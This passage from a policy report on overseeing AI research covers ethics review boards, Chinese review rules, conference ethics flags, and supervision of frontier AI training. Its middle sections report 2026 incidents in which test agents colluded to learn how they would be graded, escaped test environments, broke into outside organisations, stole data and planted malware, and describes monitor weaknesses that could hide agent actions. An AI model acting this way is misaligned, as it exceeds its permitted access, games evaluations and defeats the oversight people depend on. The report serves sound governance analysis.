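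The institute first judges the proposals on scientific merit and sends the panel only those it wants to fund. At least two panel members read each proposal, one from a field close to the project and one from a more distant field. The first panels included computer scientists, philosophers, historians and medical researchers. Each reader writes comments and scores the level of concern from one to five, but the applicants see only the comments. The panel then meets to discuss the hardest cases. Projects that raise little concern get their funding at this point, while the other teams have to answer the panel's questions. If the panel and a team can't agree, the panel may advise against funding, but the institute makes the final decision.

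A rejected team could still look for money elsewhere. Bernstein and his co-authors, several of whom founded the review, therefore argue that the review does not threaten academic freedom. They accept that the question would need more thought if many funders adopted the practice.

#### What the panel changed

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked for a response from the applicants for all six large grants and ten of the small ones, and three of the small-grant applicants had to respond more than once. It eventually supported all 41 proposals, although at least one panel member had wanted to veto several. In 26 of the 35 small proposals, panel members raised a risk that the applicants had not mentioned.

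One large project was to build AI tutors. The panel worried that software rewarded for keeping students engaged would focus on those who were easiest to engage and neglect poorer students, who drop out more often. The team promised to work with experts on educational equity throughout the project and to test the tutors with diverse groups.

The panel got a weaker commitment from a team that wanted to detect stress at work. The researchers recognised that employers and repressive governments could use the technology for surveillance, but at first promised only to take privacy seriously. When the panel pressed them, they explained how they would protect their data, but not what should happen once a company sold the product. The panel accepted a promise to explain the privacy features in every paper, although a company that builds on those papers is free to leave the features out.

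#### What researchers said

Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through the review again, and 58 per cent said it had influenced the design of their project. Among those who had been asked to respond to the panel, the figure was 67 per cent.

Interviews with 16 researchers suggested that the review had a more modest effect. Four could name a concrete change, and one of them was reconsidering the project's main research question. Six more expected the review to affect later decisions, and five reported no effect. The remaining researcher had already collected the data the panel asked about, so the advice came too late. Several researchers complained that the panel listed risks without saying how serious they were, and one engineer compared the final round of questions to busy work.

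The survey can't show that the review caused the changes. The researchers answered only after their reviews and there was no comparison group, so nobody knows what they would have done otherwise. A few had applied partly because the grants came with an ethics review. The sample was also small, and Stanford University's 95 per cent confidence interval for the share who felt an influence runs from 37 to 77 per cent. Even a reliable figure would not show whether the altered projects did less harm.

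A funder could run an experiment to test whether review causes teams to change their methods. It would randomly divide the projects it funds into two groups, giving one group the panel's comments at the start and withholding the other group's comments for a year. Assessors who did not know which group a project was in would then compare its original plan with the work done that year. Suppose that 15 per cent of teams would change their methods without a review and 35 per cent would do so after one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference by the usual statistical standard, the funder would need about 73 projects in each group, or 146 in all, which is fewer than the Stanford panel has since reviewed.

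#### Later results and copies

By November 2024 the panel had worked with more than 250 researchers on over 160 proposals, worth 67 million dollars in AI research funds. Stanford HAI (2024) reported these figures in a letter urging the US National Science Foundation to ask applicants about possible harms as well as benefits. The most common risk was bias, found in 80 per cent of the institute's projects, followed by deliberate misuse in 61 per cent. The letter contains no new survey and no count of the projects the panel has advised against funding.

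The letter describes one case in which the review had a lasting effect. A team wanted to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and realised from the examples in the application form that somebody could use the model to design poisons. The panel asked for stronger precautions than the team first offered. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and returned to the panel for help. The panel then began developing a framework for handling the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

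The founders hoped other universities would copy the model and offered to share their materials. Stanford University (2023) reported that other programmes and schools within Stanford were exploring it and that several major technology companies were using it as a model. The Stanford Daily added that researchers had asked the panel for advice outside the grant process. Copies at other universities are harder to find. The workload may be one reason, since faculty members have to read every proposal, although the founders thought a first check by staff could roughly halve the number that faculty read.

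### China's legal duty to review

China has made research review compulsory for companies as well as universities. The main rules, the Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, took effect in December 2023. Unlike the American Common Rule, they cover research that may endanger public order, health or the environment even if it involves no human subjects. Any organisation whose AI research involves ethically sensitive areas must set up a committee of at least seven people, including experts in the field, specialists in subjects such as ethics and law, and people from other organisations.

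The applicant submits the research plan, a risk assessment, an emergency plan and the source of funding. The committee considers whether the risks are reasonable given the benefits, and whether the algorithms are fair, transparent, reliable and controllable. It normally has 30 days to approve the project, approve it with changes, ask for a revised application or refuse. Any decision needs two thirds of the members present. The applicant can appeal against a refusal, but to the same committee. Starting without approval breaks the rules and can lead to penalties under other laws.

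#### The second review

Some projects also need approval from a second group of experts. The 2023 list has seven categories, including certain experiments on human embryos and the creation of new species. Three of the categories concern AI directly:

- systems that join people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes
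- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health

A provincial government or national ministry appoints at least five experts in the field, along with specialists in areas such as ethics and law. Nobody may sit on the second panel for a project that their own committee reviewed. Once a listed project has approval, the committee must normally check it at least every six months, compared with every 12 months for other projects. The organisation must enter the listed project in a national register within 30 days. The register gives the supervisor a record of planned research in each category, which neither the Common Rule nor the Stanford review provides.

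A lie-detection model that gives a police officer a score and leaves the decision to the officer might not fall into any category on the list. It is probably not highly autonomous, it does not mobilise public opinion, and it might not count as joining people and machines. The project could therefore need only one review, by the research organisation's own committee. The public opinion category, however, could cover almost any popular chatbot. It also shows that a government can use research review to control political debate as well as to prevent harm.

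#### The 2026 measures and their status

China now has a separate set of trial measures for AI. Digital Policy Alert's *China* reports that ten government departments adopted them on 20 March 2026. The industry ministry announced them on 3 April, according to *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) from the state news agency Xinhua, and they took effect when issued. The 2023 rules still apply to anything the new measures do not cover.

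The new measures keep the same three categories for the second review but require more technical detail in applications, including how the algorithm works, where the data comes from and who is likely to use the result. Local authorities may also set up service centres that review projects for organisations without a suitable committee, which should help small companies. A centre cannot carry out both the first and second reviews of a project.

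According to the unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, the rules also exempt a project from the second review if it already needs registration or approval under other regulations, such as those for generative AI services, and those regulations include ethical requirements. Many commercial chatbots could qualify. Geopolitechs compares the system to the regulation of medicines because reviewers continue to monitor projects after approval. The comparison seems too generous, since a drug company can't approve its own medicine, while most Chinese AI projects need approval only from the organisation's own committee or a centre it has chosen.

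Authorities were still building the system in May 2026, when the ministry announced a pilot programme in provinces that host national pilot zones for AI. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) lists the programme's tasks, which include refining provincial rules, guiding organisations in setting up committees and exploring how to build the service centres. There seem to be no public figures on how many AI projects the committees have refused, altered or stopped, so it is hard to tell how strictly they apply the rules. The government should have some of this information, because organisations must report on their committees' work by the end of March each year.

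### Ethics review at machine-learning conferences

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their work at large conferences, where other researchers review each paper. In 2020 one of the largest, NeurIPS, began to require a section on the work's possible good and bad consequences for society. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2024) recounts that NeurIPS relaxed this rule a year later to give authors more guidance and flexibility. It made a question about negative effects part of a longer checklist. In 2021 NeurIPS also introduced ethics guidelines, accepted several papers on condition that the authors made changes, and rejected one on ethical grounds.

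The quality of the answers varies. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies that found uneven discussion of harms and limitations. The checklist now includes a question on whether the research conforms "in every respect" with the NeurIPS code of ethics. *ARA* (2026), a paper on using AI to check whether research can be reproduced, answered yes and explained only that its authors had reviewed and followed the code. Its answer on social impact was more informative because it raised the question of how automated checks might affect peer review. Questions about particular effects seem to get better answers than requests for general assurances.

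Ordinary reviewers may also lack the training or time to judge ethical questions. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) therefore describes a separate ethics committee, which would read papers that those reviewers flag. The committee could include experts on privacy, security, philosophy and research on human subjects. It would still miss problems that the ordinary reviewers did not notice.

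#### What authors did after a warning

Nishi and colleagues examined whether such flags change research at ICLR, which publishes all its submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers. They found 2,498 papers that reviewers had flagged for ethics review. The yearly number rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The researchers traced 446 of these to a later public version and compared the two versions of each.

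| Change after the warning | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None that the researchers could see | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

Some authors in the last group had removed personally identifying information, obtained consent or added safety tests. The researchers also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected. Only three of the 25 authors agreed to an interview, and one described peer review as "really about an editorial process".

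The figure of 17 per cent could understate or overstate the effect of flags. It leaves out accepted papers, on which a conference can impose conditions, and projects that authors abandoned because of a warning. But some of the 76 teams may have changed their methods for other reasons. The figure is not far from the four in 16 Stanford researchers who could name a concrete change, but the two studies measured different things, so comparing them can't show whether earlier review works better.

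Reviewing earlier still makes sense because, by the time a conference receives a paper, the authors have usually collected the data and built the system. Nishi and colleagues propose that authors submit their plans for ethics review before the full paper, and that they confidentially disclose any earlier ethics flags when they submit it elsewhere. Disclosure would be easier to introduce because it needs no new review stage, and it would stop authors from escaping a valid objection by changing conferences.

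### How review fails and how a supervisor can tell

*Why research ethics should add retrospective review* (Dawson, Lignou and colleagues, 2019) argues that some researchers now treat ethics approval as a hurdle to clear before the real work. The clearest sign of this is an ethics statement that would fit any other project equally well. A high approval rate is weaker evidence, since the Stanford panel approved every project but first asked 16 of the 41 teams for a response. A supervisor should instead count how many applications changed during review and check whether the changes affected the methods or only the wording.

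**Reviewers without the right expertise.** Inexperienced reviewers tend to comment on what they know. At Stanford, panel members raised issues that were the IRB's responsibility on six of the 35 small projects. A supervisor could send the same proposal to two panels and see whether they identify the same dangers.

That test won't reveal a danger that both panels overlook. The seven most common risks in Stanford HAI's letter include bias, misuse and errors by users, but not the risk that a model evades its developers' control. University projects may rarely create that risk, or the reviewers may not be looking for it. The supervisor could check whether reviewers notice it by submitting an invented proposal with a known danger of this kind.

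**Projects that change after approval.** An AI team can replace its project's main model in an afternoon. A team approved to study facial expressions might switch to a newer general model halfway through and discover that it can detect lies. The supervisor can find such changes by comparing the approved plan with the published paper or released software. It is also a warning sign if a committee's files contain no reports of changes, because few research projects go exactly to plan.

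Annual or six-monthly checks are too infrequent to catch a change like this when it happens. A better rule would require a new review whenever a team replaces its main model, adds a new kind of data or decides to release something it had planned to keep private. Dawson and colleagues also recommend reviewing research after it ends, which would let committees learn what they missed.

The Stanford review works because researchers need the institute's money, but frontier AI companies don't, so the committee can't make them submit to review. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has suggested that companies might use IRBs too. Microsoft's research division has had its own ethics review since 2013, and the review considers effects on communities and societies. But a company that sets up a committee voluntarily can also ignore or abolish it.

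Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies make access to some other resource, such as permission to hire staff, depend on completing the review. At a frontier company, the obvious choice is computing power. A research team would get time on the company's chips only after completing the review, and a law could require the company to record each decision. The supervisor could then compare those records with the models the company uses or releases. If a model has no matching review, either the company skipped the review or the rules did not cover the project.

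## Supervising training and testing inside AI companies

Reviewers approve a research plan, but a model can do damage while the company carries it out. Limits on use come too late to prevent this, because they apply only once someone uses the finished product. Until 2026 this objection rested mostly on hypothetical cases. Then several companies disclosed that models had left their test environments and entered other organisations' computers.

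MacCarthy and Beier (2026) conclude in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that regulation has to cover development itself. They attribute the trouble to poor procedures for developing and testing models, before any outsider had access to them, rather than to companies selling models without adequate safeguards. They want policymakers to oversee the writing of scientifically based protocols for AI research.

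Controlling releases does not solve this problem. According to Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 commentary, the Trump administration revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies at the government's request. Both measures restricted who could use a model, and neither prevented the best-known incident of the year, which began inside an OpenAI test a few weeks later.

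### The incidents of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, investigated and published its findings on 26 August. About 1,200 agents had taken part in the test. They should have worked separately, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) explain in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that the agents were trying to find out how the test would grade them.

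The AI auditor Anna August (2026) writes in the Noema magazine essay *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* that internal teams at OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks before anyone outside the company found out. OpenAI's agents had also attacked another software service before they reached Hugging Face. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside organisations that test its models had found activity beyond the intended boundaries. MacCarthy and Beier write that AI companies' experiments led to attacks on government websites in Australia and the United States.

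OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations, in tests going back to April. Fortune (2026) reports that a contractor had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. The models stole data in one case and planted malware in another, and nobody noticed at the time. By the end of September Anthropic had reported a fourth case and Meta had disclosed a testing incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The magazine counted disclosures from three companies, not including Google.

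The total number of incidents is uncertain. MacCarthy and Beier cite a late September report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of them. In November California sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The gap suggests that most incidents were minor, although the counts cover different companies and may use different definitions.

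AI safety researchers mostly see the incidents as a failure of alignment, the effort to get models to do what their developers intend. Kapoor and Narayanan look for a middle ground between that view and the one common among cybersecurity specialists. A supervisor can start work before anyone settles the dispute, because an inspection would begin with the same things whether the fault lay in the models or in the barriers around them: the test environment, its network connections and the records of what the models did.

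Existing law leaves gaps. Breaking into someone's computer is a crime almost everywhere, but criminal law usually requires intent, and the engineers running these tests did not intend any break-in. A victim can sue the company for damages, but only if it knows which company to sue. The organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered in the spring could hardly have known before July.

### Registers, reports and audits

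August's essay begins with a much smaller incident. A university hired her to audit a chatbot that answered questions about things like the academic calendar, and she found that it had started opening students' personal records. The engineers had noticed this in the access logs and fixed it, but they made no official record because no rule required one. August calls this a near miss, a failure that did no harm but might next time.

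She proposes requiring companies to register frontier models before deployment, report incidents by a fixed legal deadline, and give independent auditors access to their test environments as well as their released products. She writes of these requirements that "None of them asks anyone to slow down". She offers them as an alternative to a pause, which she thinks is unlikely because no company or country can risk stopping first.

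#### Registration

A register shows the supervisor which models exist and who is responsible for them. August would require an entry before deployment. If she means public release, the requirement would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released the model. It would be better to register a model before training begins, when the company already knows roughly how many operations the training will take, where it will happen and who is in charge. European law already comes close to this with its two-week deadline for notifying the Commission.

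The register should have a separate entry for unusually dangerous tests. OpenAI explains that some tests of hacking ability deliberately lower a model's safeguards to measure abilities that the safeguards would normally block. An escape from such a test could do the most damage. The entry should also name any contractors, because each outside tester adds a place from which a model can escape, even though the testing is meant to make models safer. Two of OpenAI's outside testers reported incidents, and a contractor's mistake contributed to Anthropic's.

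The register would still be useful if companies kept their training data and model designs out of it. Because a company could fail to register a model, the supervisor would have to compare the register with chip sales and the activity of large data centres. The supervisor can penalise a company for leaving a model out and use the entries to decide where to send inspectors, but registration alone gives it no grounds to stop a properly registered project.

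#### Incident reports

An incident report describes what went wrong as the company understands it. A fixed deadline prevents the company from waiting until it has a complete or flattering explanation.

The effect of a reporting deadline depends on when it starts to run. If the law required a report within 72 hours of the company learning of an incident, OpenAI's report on Hugging Face would have been due on 23 July, a week after the victim's own announcement. Anthropic would not have had to report anything between April and its search of the records in July, and a company that never searched would never have to report. A better rule would count the time from when the company knew or should have known of the incident, and would require it to search the records of every test within a set time, such as 14 days.

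A duty to report near misses would give supervisors earlier warning. If OpenAI had had to report the signs its teams saw, a supervisor might have learned of the problem before the July attack. August notes that a near miss without harm does not count as a serious incident under the EU AI Act. For high-risk systems, even the duty to report serious incidents begins only in December 2027.

If companies submitted 20,000 reports a year and each took an hour to read, the supervisor would need about 12 full-time staff to read them. A national regulator could afford that, but most of the reading would concern trivial faults. A legislature could instead require a prompt report whenever a model contacts an outside computer without permission, and a monthly summary of everything else.

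*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies of incident reporting in safety-critical industries. It discusses thresholds for mandatory reporting and channels for voluntary reporting, and compares agencies that regulate an industry with agencies that only collect reports. American aviation has both kinds of agency. Pilots can report near misses confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them, and the regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that they report promptly. An AI engineer who had misconfigured a test would probably be more willing to report the mistake on similar terms.

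The company still writes the report, so it can describe an escape as a software fault or leave out causes it has not investigated. The supervisor should therefore be able to demand the underlying records. It could also order the company to keep the test offline until someone finds the cause, and it could warn other developers to look for the same problem. Such warnings can work. Anthropic discovered its break-ins only because OpenAI had announced one.

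#### Audits that reach the test environment

An audit gives the supervisor evidence independent of the company's own account. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors examine the whole organisation, not just individual models, including internal deployment, information security and how managers make safety decisions. In a test environment, an auditor would check whether the network connections match the plan, whether the monitoring software raises an alarm when someone stages an escape, and whether anybody reads the alarms. Such an audit could have found Anthropic's break-ins earlier, since the records that revealed them already existed.

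August starts every engagement by asking for records of unexpected behaviour in testing and deployment, and says that most organisations can't produce any. A duty to undergo audits will therefore achieve little without a duty to keep records.

Companies have good reason to withhold a model's weights, since anyone who copied them could run the model. Auditors want to hide their test questions because a company could train the model to answer them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial in which the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and Google protected both the weights and the questions. They first approved the code that would run in a secure enclave, a part of a computer that keeps its contents hidden even from the computer's owner. The encrypted weights and questions then entered the enclave, and only AVERI could decrypt and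 grade the answers. The trial used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which was far from Google's most capable model. The method also tests only a model's answers, so it would not reveal a test environment left connected to the internet.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes assurance levels that state what each kind of audit can and can't conclude, which would help a supervisor tell a thorough audit from a superficial one with a similar name. The first level would be the baseline for all frontier AI, and the most advanced developers would soon move to the second. The paper also calls for many more auditors and credible oversight of them. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, warns that AI systems are developing faster than the methods for evaluating them. An auditor who checks an environment against last year's escapes may therefore approve one that newer models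 can escape.

### If an audit finds a training run unsafe

August claims that nobody has to slow down, and the requirements themselves don't force anyone to. A company can fill in a register in an afternoon, and an auditor can read records while training continues. But August also wants oversight that is "enforced and executed", so somebody has to act when an audit finds a training run unsafe.

Suppose an auditor discovers that a model in training can reach the internet and that nobody reads the alarms. The supervisor could order the company to cut the connection the same day and fix its monitoring within a week, with almost no effect on training. But if the model had learned to evade the monitoring, the company might have to return to an earlier saved version and repeat weeks of work. If nobody knew how to remove the behaviour, the supervisor would have to stop the run or let it continue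 despite the danger.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an auditor finds a fault serious enough to stop a 100-day training run, and that the fault takes 20 days to correct. The average delay would be 0.1 × 20, or two days. A six-month pause would delay every company by about 180 days, whether or not its training was safe. August is thus right that her approach would slow companies far less than a pause, at least for faults that engineers can correct.

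If a supervisor ordered a company to stop because of a fault with no known remedy, the stop would last until somebody found one. Such faults could well arise, since MacCarthy and Beier describe alignment as an unsolved technical problem. Frontier companies also train their models in similar ways, so a fault in one company's model may be present in the others. A supervisor who ordered each of them to stop for the same reason would in effect have imposed a moratorium.

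August could reply that such an order affects only companies that fail an inspection, and that vehicle inspections aren't seen as a campaign against driving. That is a fair answer if the supervisor publishes its grounds for stopping a run in advance, because otherwise companies can't know what they are agreeing to. American developers have faced this uncertainty with releases. Hyperdimensional complained in June that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval, so approval would be refused each time until a standard existed.

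Training lasts weeks or months, so an auditor who reports only at the end of a long assessment may be describing a run that is already over. Auditors therefore need the right to alert the supervisor immediately, and the supervisor needs the power to respond. The European Commission might have that power over some models, but the AI Act's exemption for research makes it doubtful that the power applies before a release. In the United States, the power depends on bills that Congress has not yet passed.

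### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator could give such an alert, because the evaluator is inside the company during training and testing. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for embedded evaluators in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" (12 September 2026). He also wanted the industry to coordinate its pace of progress and governments to cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match it.

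Coordination between companies is harder. Gabriela Ramos, a former assistant director-general of UNESCO who oversaw its recommendation on the ethics of AI, asks whether American antitrust law would allow large competitors to restrict their output together. A single company can give evaluators access without raising this antitrust question, which may be why this part of Amodei's plan has advanced furthest.

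#### What the evaluators may see and publish

OpenAI had already tried this on a small scale. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers found several new weaknesses, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it was using, but the researchers had not verified the fixes. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published a broad summary.

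In October Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier study narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

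OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models as they train, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reproduces the four claims that Apollo will check: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

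The terms vary a good deal:

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | METR at Anthropic, announced in October | Apollo at OpenAI, agreed in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | One from each organisation | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, flagged behaviour and approved staff |
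| Publication | A broad summary | METR's own assessment, with no veto for Anthropic | Two reports |
| Redactions | The evaluators could not disclose them independently | Only in narrow categories, and METR may dispute them in public | OpenAI may request them for confidential material, and Apollo may explain their effect |

Anthropic keeps customer data, legally privileged documents and the architecture of its models off limits. The first two exclusions are reasonable, but architecture can matter for safety. For example, if a new design let a model reason without producing readable text, monitors would have much less to examine, and an evaluator might not know why. NDTV reports that disputes of this kind have been a main obstacle in the negotiations, since a trade secret can also be evidence of risk.

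#### Whether the promises have been kept

Altman had promised "employee-like access", and several researchers say that OpenAI has not provided it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal chat. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. thezvi considers the four evaluators credible and the work valuable, but concludes that the agreements fall short of what Altman promised.

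OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list. This doesn't fully answer Von Arx's objection, because employees help evaluators find problems they have overlooked, and evaluators can't ask to discuss a problem nobody has mentioned. An employee with bad news may also prefer to speak without OpenAI present.

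Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. A supervisor should read such statements closely, since repeated refusals on one subject would be a good reason to send an inspector.

None of the evaluators can order a company to do anything. They can tell its managers about a danger and eventually tell the public, with some details redacted. An embedded evaluator sees more than any outside auditor but still cannot stop a training run. A law could address this by requiring evaluators to report serious dangers to the supervisor within a day and forbidding companies to redact those reports.

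### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 applies to more companies. In it, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to four layers of control. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates that the White House and the companies added on 3 December.

| Layer | Date |
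|---|---|
| Internal controls on models during training and deployment | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team to check that the controls work | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent committee of the board | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The first layer answers the objection to limits on use, because the companies agreed to monitor models during training and to prevent them from entering technical systems in unintended ways. But the accord creates no legal duty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it neither creates a common, government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method. A company could therefore hire an auditor on time but give it little to examine, and readers could not easily compare two companies' results. The internal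 team and the board committee are supposed to make sure any problems get corrected. If an auditor found a training run unsafe, the company itself would decide whether to stop it.

By early December OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements that might count towards the external audit. OpenAI says that its four agreements support its commitments under the accord. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI do not seem to have publicly announced similar arrangements. In Google's trial with AVERI, an outside evaluator tested one model's answers rather than the company's controls. The accord says that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The government's Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on 4 October, has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).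 Its report should appear around the beginning of February 2027, just after the last of the companies' deadlines.

A supervisor could learn a good deal from the 31 December deadline if the six companies published their contracts with the auditors. The contracts would show whether the auditors may enter test environments and speak to staff in private, and whom they must tell about a danger. Without this information, the public will know only that the companies have hired auditors.

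### Who should choose the overseers

Ramos objects to companies running their own oversight. She asks who selects the embedded evaluators, and whether a body under the industry's control should make decisions that affect everyone. Demis Hassabis, who recently stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind, has been developing a standards body that would be a partnership between government and industry. Ramos thinks companies would have too much influence over its operation, finances and organisation. She also suspects that Amodei's proposals are partly an attempt to forestall regulation, but she welcomes his call to slow down because governments could use the time to build public oversight.

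Anthropic replies that it has put conditions on its choice of evaluator. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators must be competent and independent of the developer, so they may not, for instance, own its shares or receive funding from it. Anthropic also gave up the right to veto METR's findings. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that the company compares the arrangement to regulators stationing permanent examiners in the largest banks.

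These conditions address the complaint about money better than the complaint about selection. An evaluator who takes no money from Anthropic still depends on it for access, and may soften a report in the hope of keeping it. The comparison with banks supports Ramos, because a bank does not choose its examiners and can't send them away. American national banks pay for their supervision through fees to the regulator, which employs the examiners and decides where they work.

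A legislature could apply the same arrangement to AI. Frontier companies would pay a fee in proportion to the computing power they use, and the supervisor would assign evaluators from an approved list and rotate them every few years. Companies could object to an evaluator who worked for a competitor, but not to one who had written a critical report. CNA reports that companies fear evaluators could carry confidential information to rivals, and this concern is partly justified. But METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so those companies evidently believe contracts can manage the risk.

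The harder problem is finding enough qualified people. Ramos says assessing models within the 30 days allowed by Trump's June order would require massive public-sector expertise. Hyperdimensional reported in the same month that CAISI, the government's AI testing body, had been under a stop-work order for much of the preceding crisis, and that officials had dismissed its new head within days of hiring him. Until governments have their own experts, they may have to rely on the same few organisations the companies have chosen, though governments could still take over assigning those organisations.

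## Responding when a capability reaches the limit

An embedded evaluator may discover that a model has become dangerous, but this does little good if nobody has decided what to do next. A limit set in advance therefore needs a procedure for responding when a model approaches it. Several AI companies have written their own procedures, and in 2026 an OpenAI model reached the highest level in the company's procedure for the first time.

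### Turning a limit into a procedure

The procedure needs a capability threshold, a test for it, a safety margin, a named decision-maker and a response fixed in advance. For an invented capability such as lie reading, a legislature could set the threshold at 95 correct answers in 100. Every three months, each company would test its newest model on recorded interviews that the supervisor had kept secret. If the model got 80 right, the company would have to warn the supervisor, who would have 14 days to confirm the result. If it got 95 right, the company would have to keep the model inside the test environment until the supervisor had approved the safeguards against its use by police and employers.

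Without a named decision-maker, staff could keep discussing an alarming result until the model was on sale. If nobody had agreed on the response in advance, the people choosing it would have a finished model that was expensive to train and rivals close behind, so entrenchment would already have begun.

Company policies already contain many of these parts. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists timetables for testing, some form of oversight, and commitments to halt development if a dangerous capability emerges before the company can put safeguards in place. A company that makes this commitment to halt is promising to carry out a conditional pause by itself.

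### How early the warning must sound

The size of the safety margin depends on how fast the capability grows and how long the response takes. Suppose a capability doubles every four months and a company needs six months to prepare its safeguards. Six months is one and a half doublings, so the capability will grow by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, during the preparations. The company must be warned when the capability reaches about 35 per cent of the limit. If the preparations take 12 months, the capability doubles three times and the warning must come at 12.5 per cent.

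In general, if the capability doubles every *d* months and the response takes *r* months, the warning level as a share of the limit is

2^(−*r*/*d*)

| Time needed to respond | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 59% | 74% |
| 6 months | 25% | 35% | 55% |
| 12 months | 6% | 12.5% | 30% |

The doubling times in the table come from measurements of task length. METR gives models tasks and records how long a skilled person needs for each one. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 50 per cent of the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are close to four months, although the institute's estimate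 uses an 80 per cent success rate.

A supervisor could use the same scale for a limit. Suppose the limit is reached when a model can carry out, without help, a break-in that would take an expert 40 hours. If the length of break-in that models can manage doubles every four months and the response takes six months, the warning must come when a model can manage a 14-hour break-in. If the response takes 12 months, the warning must come at five hours.

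METR considers its readings above 16 hours unreliable because its current set has too few tasks that long. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and the best models now complete most of its tasks. It could therefore say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. A supervisor whose measurements had the same ceiling could tell whether a model had reached a warning level of 14 hours, but not whether the model had reached the corresponding limit of 40 hours. If the limit were 160 hours, even the warning level of 57 hours would be too high to measure reliably.

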